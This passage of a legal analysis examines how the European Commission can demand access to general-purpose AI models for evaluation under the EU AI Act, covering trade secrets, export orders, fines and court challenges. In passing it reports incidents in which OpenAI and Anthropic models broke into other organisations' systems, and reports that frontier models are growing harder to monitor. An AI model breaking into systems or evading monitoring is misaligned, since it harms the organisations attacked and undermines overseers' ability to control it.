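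| The previous model, from a separate pre-training run | No, but the Commission can evaluate it separately if it is on the EU market |
| The next model, still in training | Probably not, unless the company already uses it in a way that counts as placing it on the market |

Article 2(8) excludes activities, such as testing, from the Act. A saved copy of a model is not an activity, so a provider could not rely on Article 2(8) by objecting that the version without safeguards never left the company. The Commission would be examining a product that is on sale by looking at an earlier state of it.

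The Act also imposes some duties during development. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold for systemic risk, and it may learn this before training is complete. Lexis+, a legal information service, notes that the Commission recognises in its questions and answers on general-purpose models that certain duties relate to the development stage. Scannell's "very clearly" is therefore too strong for a model that is being developed for the market.

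Still, a duty to notify is much less demanding than a duty to let officials test an unfinished model. Under recital 97, the duties of model providers should apply once the model is on the market. A provider would have a good chance of overturning a decision ordering access to a model that is still in training and nobody uses.

The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider could ask the Court to define a model more narrowly, but this might increase its obligations. If every update were a new model, each one would need its own documentation and, for the most capable models, its own risk assessment.

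### Models from before August 2025

The broad definition also helps some providers. Article 111(3) gives providers until 2 August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply. If a provider released a model in June 2025 and has improved it every few months since without a new pre-training run, it is still the June 2025 model under the Commission's approach. In *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), Clifford Chance reads the guidelines this way for changes by the original provider, but thinks the rules should apply to another company that significantly changes such a model after 2 August 2025. The Commission could not easily treat a version without safeguards as the same model as the one on sale while treating last month's update as a new model.

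It is less clear whether the extra time covers evaluations. Article 111(3) refers to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation", which include the duty to give access, so a provider could argue that it need not give the Commission access to an older model until August 2027. The Commission would reply that the extra time is for bringing the model into line with the Act, for instance by reconstructing records of its training data, and that giving an evaluator access requires no such preparation.

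The provider has the better argument if the Commission wants to check compliance, because the provider does not yet have to meet the duties in question. Its argument is weaker if the Commission is investigating systemic risk, since an old model can be as dangerous as a new one. No court appears to have decided the point, and it may never matter much, because a provider that wins gains only a delay, with less than eight months of it left by December 2026.

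### Infrastructure and secrets that belong to someone else

Many providers rent the computers their models run on from cloud companies, or let other businesses host the model. When the European Commission consulted on its draft Implementing Regulation, BSA objected that such a provider "may lack contractual or legal authority" to give the Commission access to those computers. BSA asked the Commission to seek access only to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. The Commission did not add that limit to the final regulation.

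BSA relied on the wording of Article 92(3), which refers only to the model. BSA is right, at least, that the duty binds only the provider, so the Commission cannot use Article 92 to order a cloud company to give it access to a data centre.

A provider that rents computers from a cloud company can itself create accounts for the evaluators on those machines and start a separate copy of the model for them, but it cannot give them the cloud company's management software or physical access to its building. The Commission could hardly fine the provider for failing to give that access, because a fine under Article 101 requires intention or negligence.

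The provider would have a weaker case if it had itself agreed to the obstacle. A hosting contract that keeps regulators out looks like one of the constraints that the Implementing Regulation forbids. A provider negotiating a contract now should reserve the right to admit the Commission's evaluators.

BSA thought the problem was particularly acute for open-weight models, which may run on thousands of computers that have no connection to the original developer. But the Commission needs the provider's help least with these models, because it can download the weights and run them on any suitable machine. It would have to ask the provider only for what is not public, such as the training code. How a particular bank has set up its copy is mostly a question about the bank's AI system.

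BSA also wanted a separate mechanism for the Commission to deal directly with hosting companies. The Commission can already ask these companies to help, but it could not have used an implementing regulation to compel them, because such a regulation cannot add duties to the Act.

Whether evaluators can obtain a partner's secrets also depends mainly on who has the material. If the provider holds the source code of a partner's software under licence, an access decision can require it to show that code, and the Trade Secrets Directive treats the disclosure as lawful. If the partner supplied only a finished program and kept the source code, the provider can hand over only the program. Article 92 does not oblige the partner to help, since it is not the model's provider, so the partner may be able to keep its trade secret from the evaluators.

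A company probably could not avoid producing sensitive code by moving it to a subsidiary, because a parent company that can tell its subsidiary to produce the code can comply with the decision.

It is also unclear whether licensed training data is part of a model. The Commission can ask for information about the data under Article 91, and the provider's technical documentation must describe it. A demand under Article 92 for all of a hospital group's licensed records would need a much stronger justification, and EU data protection law would also apply. If an evaluation involves a partner's secrets, the provider should tell the Commission whose they are, because officials may not otherwise recognise them.

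Under the Commission's guidelines, a business that significantly modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification.

The guidelines also cover a developer that has clearly excluded the EU from its distribution. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, that company counts as the model's provider. It can give evaluators whatever access it has, but it may never have seen the training code. The developer has the code but is not the provider, so the Commission may be unable to require anyone to hand it over.

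### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

Some trade agreements seem to forbid the access to source code that Article 92(3) allows. In its agreement with Japan, which took effect in 2019, the EU promised not to require access to the source code of software that a Japanese person or company owns. Its 2020 agreement with the United Kingdom contains a very similar promise.

Both agreements have exceptions. The British one allows a regulator to require source code under laws that protect the public safety of users online, if there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. That fits an evaluation of systemic risk fairly well. The Japanese clause is more awkward for the Commission. Its specific exceptions concern competition law, intellectual property and government procurement, so the Commission would have to rely on the agreement's general exceptions, such as the one for measures necessary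 to protect public security. Neither clause mentions model weights, which are not source code in the ordinary sense because nobody writes them.

Even if the Commission broke one of these promises, the provider could not refuse access on that ground. Both agreements create obligations between governments and give companies no rights they can enforce in court. A developer in Tokyo could ask the Japanese government to complain to the EU. EU courts try to interpret legislation consistently with the EU's international agreements, but Article 92(3) expressly mentions source code, so they have little room to interpret it differently.

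Most of the leading providers are American, and the EU does not appear to have made any such promise to the United States. Their August 2025 joint statement on trade covers some digital trade barriers, but it is not a treaty and contains no source-code clause. The US agreement with Mexico and Canada does contain one, with an exception for regulators' investigations, but the EU is not a party to it. In October 2023, the US withdrew its support for a source-code rule in the World Trade Organization's talks on electronic commerce.

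The WTO's TRIPS agreement does bind the EU in its dealings with the US. It requires members to protect secret information from being acquired in a way "contrary to honest commercial practices", a phrase that doesn't naturally describe an inspection under a published law.

### When another government forbids access

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after the US Department of Commerce issued an order on national security grounds. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that this affected users in Europe and elsewhere. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) describes the order as "Americans-only" and reports the Commission's response that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

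The order applied whether or not anything about the models was secret. It stopped people from using them at all, even as ordinary customers, and that kind of access is the hardest to call a trade secret. A company also cannot waive its government's prohibition, although it is free to share its own secrets.

Evaluating the model at the provider's office in San Francisco might protect the weights very well, but it might also be as illegal as sending them to Brussels. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export.

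If such an order came before a model's release and the provider never supplied the model in the EU, Article 92 would not normally apply. If the order came after release, the Commission could still want to know whether the provider had complied with the AI Act while the model was on sale, even if the model was later suspended. The provider would then have a duty under EU law to give access and a duty under US law to refuse it.

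EU law generally gives little weight to duties under foreign law. In the *Wood Pulp* case of 1988, American exporters told the Court of Justice that the EU could not penalise an export cartel that US law exempted from its own competition rules. The Court answered that US law allowed the cartel but did not require it, so the exporters could have obeyed both US and EU law. It did not decide what happens when a company cannot obey both.

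A more recent dispute is closer to an evaluation. In 2024, Commission officials investigating foreign subsidies asked the European subsidiaries of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, for employees' emails on servers in China. The companies said that Chinese law prevented them from complying. The President of the General Court refused to suspend the demand, and the companies lost their appeal in March 2025. Judges would understandably be reluctant to accept this argument, since any government could otherwise exempt its companies from EU supervision by passing a law. But these rulings only decided whether to suspend the demand, and a direct order about a named model is a clearer prohibition than a general statute.

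The EU sometimes goes further and forbids its businesses to obey foreign law. Its 1996 blocking statute does this for certain US sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. The statute applies only to the laws on its list, so a provider would not normally break it by following an export order about AI. A confidentiality agreement under New York law is a smaller obstacle than a government order, because the usual remedy for breach is damages.

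A provider facing conflicting demands from the US and the EU should apply for a US licence to admit the evaluators, and show the Commission the US order and any reply to the application. It should also give the evaluators access to whatever the order does not cover, which may include the documentation and older models. These steps would be good evidence that the provider was not using the order as an excuse, but they would not make a refusal lawful under EU law. The Commission might do better to raise the matter with the US government, because fining the provider would not lift the order.

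## What happens when a provider refuses

A provider that defies an access decision risks a fine and, in serious cases, an order restricting its model in the EU. But the Commission cannot simply seize the model. It is hard to predict how firmly the Commission would respond to a refusal, because its enforcement so far has mostly concerned documents.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

Before the Commission's powers took effect, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, said that information requests and, "where necessary, access to models" would become mandatory in August 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. By early December the Commission seems to have sent only information requests.

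Virkkunen confirmed the Commission's first requests to developers in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how they monitor its use after release, and how much access they give to outside evaluators. It had also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. The question about evaluators could matter in a later dispute over access, since a provider that lets a private testing firm examine a model's internals will find it hard to argue that the Commission should accept only API access.

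Virkkunen did not name the recipients at first. In October she said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents about the incidents in which their models broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

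The Commission later asked both companies for more detail on the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies have since changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report described by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not ordered either company to give access to a model. No access decision against any other provider appears to be public either.

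It is harder to know whether any provider has withheld information as a trade secret. None of these reports mentions such a refusal, but the companies' replies are not public, and the press might not report a refusal to answer a single question.

The Commission may be preparing to go further. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office seeks experts for a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, presumably evaluations by people working inside the company. Uuk also reports that The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders in an open letter to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

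### ENISA's wait for Mythos 5

The best-known delay in giving an EU body access to a model involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Anthropic's Mythos 5, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. The negotiation was over voluntary access, so it is not an example of a provider refusing to comply with an access decision.

Anthropic presented Mythos in April 2026 and at first let only a small group of vetted organisations use it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the company proposed access for ENISA in late May, after the EU lobbied for it, and that the two sides then discussed the terms for months. The US export order in June delayed access further. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the model. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)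 counts the three months from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners.

OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra much more quickly, within about a week of the model's release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The article treats both cases as early examples of the AI Act being applied, but it wrongly places the access power in Article 55, which sets out providers' duties. Article 92 gives that power to the Commission, not to ENISA.

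Until 2 August the Commission could not have ordered Anthropic to give it access. After that date it could have tried, but Anthropic might have replied that a model with such a limited release was not on the EU market.

The terms of ENISA's access also show that a provider can negotiate limits. According to Techzine, ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and does not have the newer Mythos 5.1. Under an access decision, the Commission would set the terms. It could hardly accept a ban on offensive testing if it wanted to know how much the model would help an attacker.

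Techzine also reports that the Commission and ENISA are working on a plan for structured access to advanced models. The plan includes a secure testing platform, developed with the Commission's Joint Research Centre and due by the end of 2026. A provider worried about where its model will run should ask whether the Commission intends to use that platform.

### From a missed deadline to a fine

Suppose the Commission orders a provider to let its evaluators fine-tune a copy of a model on the provider's premises by 31 March. The provider replies that the weights are a trade secret and does nothing more. Under the Implementing Regulation, the case could then proceed as follows:

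1. **The deadline passes.** The provider could have asked for an extension beforehand, but the Commission may refuse one that would harm its investigation.
2. **The Commission opens proceedings.** Article 5 allows this but does not require it.
3. **The provider receives preliminary findings.** These set out the case against it, and the provider may then ask to see the Commission's file.
4. **The provider replies in writing.** It has at least 21 days and no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not provide for an oral hearing.
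5. **The Commission decides.** It may impose a fine. If it finds no grounds for one, it must close the proceedings, but it can reopen them later, for example if the provider misled it.

Euractiv describes an approach to information requests in which the Commission sends a second request before a company faces a fine. The Act does not require this second request. A provider should not count on one after an access decision, because that decision is already a binding order with a deadline.

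Under Article 101(1)(d) of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" fails to give it access to a model for an evaluation (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). The Commission does not have to prove that the model is dangerous or that the provider broke any other rule.

A refusal to protect trade secrets would almost certainly be intentional, even if the provider sincerely believed that the law allowed it. In *Schenker*, a 2013 competition case about freight companies in Austria, the Court of Justice held that a company cannot escape a fine by showing that its lawyer wrongly advised that its conduct was legal. A provider that relied on confident legal advice about trade secrets would be in much the same position.

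The requirement of intention or negligence helps a provider that tried to comply. If a fire destroys the server the evaluators were going to use, the provider is probably not at fault for the missed deadline, but it would be if it then waited three months to set up a replacement.

### How large the fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage determines the maximum once turnover exceeds €500 million. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A provider with a turnover of €300 million could be fined up to €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €9 million.

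The maximum fine is a larger share of turnover for small companies. €15 million is 5% of a €300 million turnover and half of a €30 million turnover. The Commission must consider proportionality and the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, so a small provider that withheld one file for two weeks should pay far less than the maximum.

The AI Act is less clear about whose turnover counts when the provider belongs to a larger group. Article 101 refers to the provider's own turnover, while Article 99, which covers fines for breaches involving AI systems, refers to an "undertaking", which in competition law can include a parent company. If a small subsidiary is formally the provider of a technology group's model, the group could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. The Commission would probably resist this, since groups could then easily avoid fines based on their full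 turnover.

The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for breaking the Act's substantive rules on models, so a provider cannot lower its maximum fine by hiding evidence of a worse infringement. This is stricter than the Digital Services Act, which caps fines at 6% of turnover for breaking its main rules but at only 1% for obstructing an investigation.

A provider that refuses access gains little by waiting for the five-year time limit on fines to expire. Under Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation, the limit for continuing conduct starts to run only when that conduct ends. A refusal probably counts as continuing conduct, so the five years would not begin until the provider gave access or the duty to do so ended.

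### Daily penalties

In competition cases the Commission can also set a penalty for each day of delay, as it threatened to do to Qualcomm. It is doubtful whether the Commission can do this to a model provider.

Article 101 of the Act gives the Commission the power to impose fines, but the sentence granting that power does not mention periodic penalty payments. Those payments appear elsewhere in Article 101, in the list of factors that determine the amount, and in Articles 10 and 11 of the Implementing Regulation, which set time limits for imposing and enforcing "fines or periodic penalty payments". Neither law sets a daily rate or a maximum for these payments. The Digital Services Act sets both in a separate article.

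The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984), a case about agricultural aid, that a penalty needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". Passing references to periodic payments probably do not meet that standard, and they may be left over from a law the drafters used as a model. But they show that someone expected periodic penalties to exist, which gives the Commission some basis for arguing that they do.

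Without daily penalties, the Commission can still take the length of a refusal into account when it sets a fine. It could also adopt a second access decision and impose another fine if the provider ignored that too. This is slower than a daily penalty, and a wealthy provider might prefer to pay the fines rather than give access.

### Orders to change or withdraw the model

Losing the EU market could cost a large provider more than a fine. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model only where this is "necessary and appropriate". Failure to comply with such a request is a separate ground for a fine under Article 101.

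A refusal on its own would not normally justify withdrawing a model from the market. If the provider gives the Commission everything except one disputed training script, withdrawing a model that millions of people use would be disproportionate. The case for a restriction would be much stronger if outside researchers had shown that the model could help people make a biological weapon, and the provider then refused to let anyone check whether its safeguards worked.

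The Commission could respond to a refusal more mildly by asking the provider to cooperate with the evaluation. Article 93(1)(a) lets it ask a provider to take measures to comply with Article 53, which includes the duty to cooperate with the Commission. A provider that ignored this as well would have failed to comply with two separate requests.

Under Article 93, the Commission may also hold a structured dialogue before it asks for a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, such as blocking certain uses of the model, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. The Commission would find it harder to accept such an offer from a provider that was refusing an evaluation, because it might have no way to check whether the commitments were adequate.

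### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Implementing Regulation goes further than Article 93 by letting the Commission order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. These measures require a "prima facie finding of an infringement" and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal might be enough for the prima facie finding, but it does not by itself show urgency.

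CCIA Europe objected, with a good textual argument, that letting the Commission temporarily ban a model exceeds the AI Act. The Act requires the Commission to set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines, and a temporary ban does not look much like either. In competition law and the regulation of online platforms, EU legislators put the Commission's interim powers in the main legislation.

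The Commission's best answer is the 1980 *Camera Care* case. The competition regulation at the time did not mention interim measures, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order them in urgent cases, because its final decision might otherwise come too late to be effective. Article 93 already lets the Commission seek the withdrawal of a model, so a temporary restriction could protect that power. However, the Court was interpreting the Commission's powers under the main regulation, and did not rule that the Commission could give itself a new power in an implementing act. The objection could succeed, though a judge would probably be reluctant to accept it while a model was causing serious harm.

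The drafting creates two more difficulties. Article 5(3) applies "before opening proceedings", so on a literal reading the Commission would lose the power once it opened proceedings, just as the case became more serious. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a provider for ignoring an interim measure, because Article 101 refers to measures under Article 93, not to those under the Implementing Regulation.

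### No power to enter and take a model

Neither Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act nor the Implementing Regulation lets officials enter a model provider's premises against its will. The Commission may demand access to the infrastructure that hosts a model, but only the provider can grant it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can impose a fine.

Competition law, by contrast, lets the Commission inspect a company's offices without warning, copy its records and seal its rooms. If the company resists, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. The Digital Services Act also provides for inspections of the largest platforms. A court is unlikely to read a similar power into Article 92, because in *Hoechst* (1989), a competition inspection case, the Court of Justice held that public authorities need a legal basis to intervene in a company's private sphere.

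The Digital Omnibus provides for on-site inspections, but only for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises. The legislators therefore considered this kind of power in July 2026 and did not extend it to model evaluations under Article 92.

The distinction could be awkward in practice, because many providers build their own products. Inspectors examining a company's chatbot might find the underlying model's weights on a server. They may have good reason to examine how the model behaves inside the chatbot, but if they copied the weights for a separate evaluation of the model, the company could cite the 2015 *Deutsche Bahn* case. In that case, the Commission told its inspectors about a second suspicion before they carried out an inspection on another subject, and they found documents related to that suspicion. The Court of Justice annulled the two later inspection decisions that relied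 on those documents.

There are several other things the Commission cannot do:

- It cannot inspect a data centre in Texas as if it were in Dublin. Many of the most capable models are trained and stored outside the EU, so even a new inspection power would often not reach the weights.
- It cannot ask a national court to hand over a model just because the provider has not complied. Under Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, national authorities enforce Commission decisions that require companies to pay money. An order to give access is not such a decision.
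- It cannot fine the provider's chief executive or engineers under Article 101, which applies only to providers.
- It cannot treat silence as proof that a model is dangerous. In anti-dumping cases, EU law lets the Commission rely on the "facts available" when a company does not cooperate, but the AI Act has no such rule for models.

Even without such a rule, a provider takes a risk by staying silent. Providers of models with systemic risk that do not follow the Code of Practice or a recognised standard must show by other means that they comply, and a provider that withholds the evidence may be unable to do this. The Commission can also use complaints, published research and tests of the version on sale as evidence.

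### Asking for different conditions

A provider that thinks an access decision goes too far can lawfully object instead of refusing access. The best time to object is before the Commission adopts the decision, when Article 94 normally gives the provider at least ten working days to comment. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the decision.

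A useful response would offer the Commission a specific alternative, rather than only stating that the model's weights are highly confidential. For example, the provider could say that the evaluators can run the same tests on a separate machine at its Dublin office from 10 March, and explain how they can verify that the machine holds the right model. If the Commission rejects the offer without giving reasons, the provider has a better case in court.

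After the decision, the provider can still ask for changes or more time, but asking does not suspend the deadline. It should also give whatever access it does not dispute, such as API access if it objects only to handing over a copy of the weights.

### Annulment and suspension

An access decision binds the provider, so the provider can ask the General Court to annul it under Article 263 of the Treaty. It has two months from notification, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission had no power to make the demand, broke an essential procedural rule, infringed EU law or misused its powers. These grounds cover claims that the decision is disproportionate or inadequately reasoned. The provider can also argue under Article 277 that part of the Implementing Regulation, such as the rule on disabling logs, is unlawful.

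Under Article 278, going to court does not suspend the duty to comply, but the court can suspend a decision if the circumstances require it. The provider has to request suspension in a separate application, which the court will consider only if the provider has also brought an action for annulment. A provider with 20 days to comply therefore needs to file both documents within those 20 days and cannot use the full two months to prepare its case.

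The President of the General Court can suspend a decision provisionally before the Commission replies. This matters when the deadline is only days away, because an ordinary ruling on suspension can take weeks or months. The provider still needs an arguable case and evidence of irreparable harm, as Pilkington had.

Article 279 lets the court order other interim measures. For example, the court could allow the tests on the provider's premises but forbid the Commission to remove a copy of the weights until the judgment. The arrangement for Meta's private documents was a similar compromise. A provider that asks for something like this is more likely to succeed than one that asks the judge to stop the whole evaluation, because the Commission would lose much less.

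If the judge refuses suspension, the provider must comply. It can appeal to the Court of Justice, but the appeal doesn't suspend the duty either. It can also continue its action for annulment. If it wins, the Commission has to remedy the consequences as far as possible, which could mean deleting the material and disregarding the results. But an evaluator who has learned a training method will still know it, which is a good reason to seek suspension first.

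### Refusing first and arguing later

A provider that refuses access and waits to challenge the access decision together with the fine may miss the deadline for challenging the decision. For example, if the Commission notifies the provider of the decision on 1 March, the provider has until about 11 May to challenge it. If the Commission then sends its preliminary findings in mid-June, the provider has until at least early July to reply to them, but it can no longer ask the court to annul the access decision.

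A provider that did not challenge the Commission's demand for the weights in time can still challenge the fine, for instance because the amount is too high or the Commission ignored its attempts to comply. But it would probably be too late to argue that the Commission never needed the weights, because EU courts treat a decision as final against a company that does not challenge it in time. In *AssiDomän Kraft* (1999), a group of Swedish pulp producers had paid their cartel fines without going to court. Other producers then won their own case against the same decision, but the Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to reconsider the Swedish companies' fines.

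A provider that challenges the access decision in time but refuses to comply is in a better position. If the court annuls the decision, EU law treats it as if it had never existed, so any fine for disobeying it should become invalid too. If the provider loses, it will have spent perhaps two years intentionally breaking the law, and the length of the refusal can increase the fine. Under Article 101(5), the court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

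Refusing may also weaken the provider's application for suspension. The provider has to show the judge that the matter is urgent, which will be harder if it waits until the Commission is about to fine it than if it applies within a week. The fine is seldom irreparable harm, because the Commission can repay it with interest.
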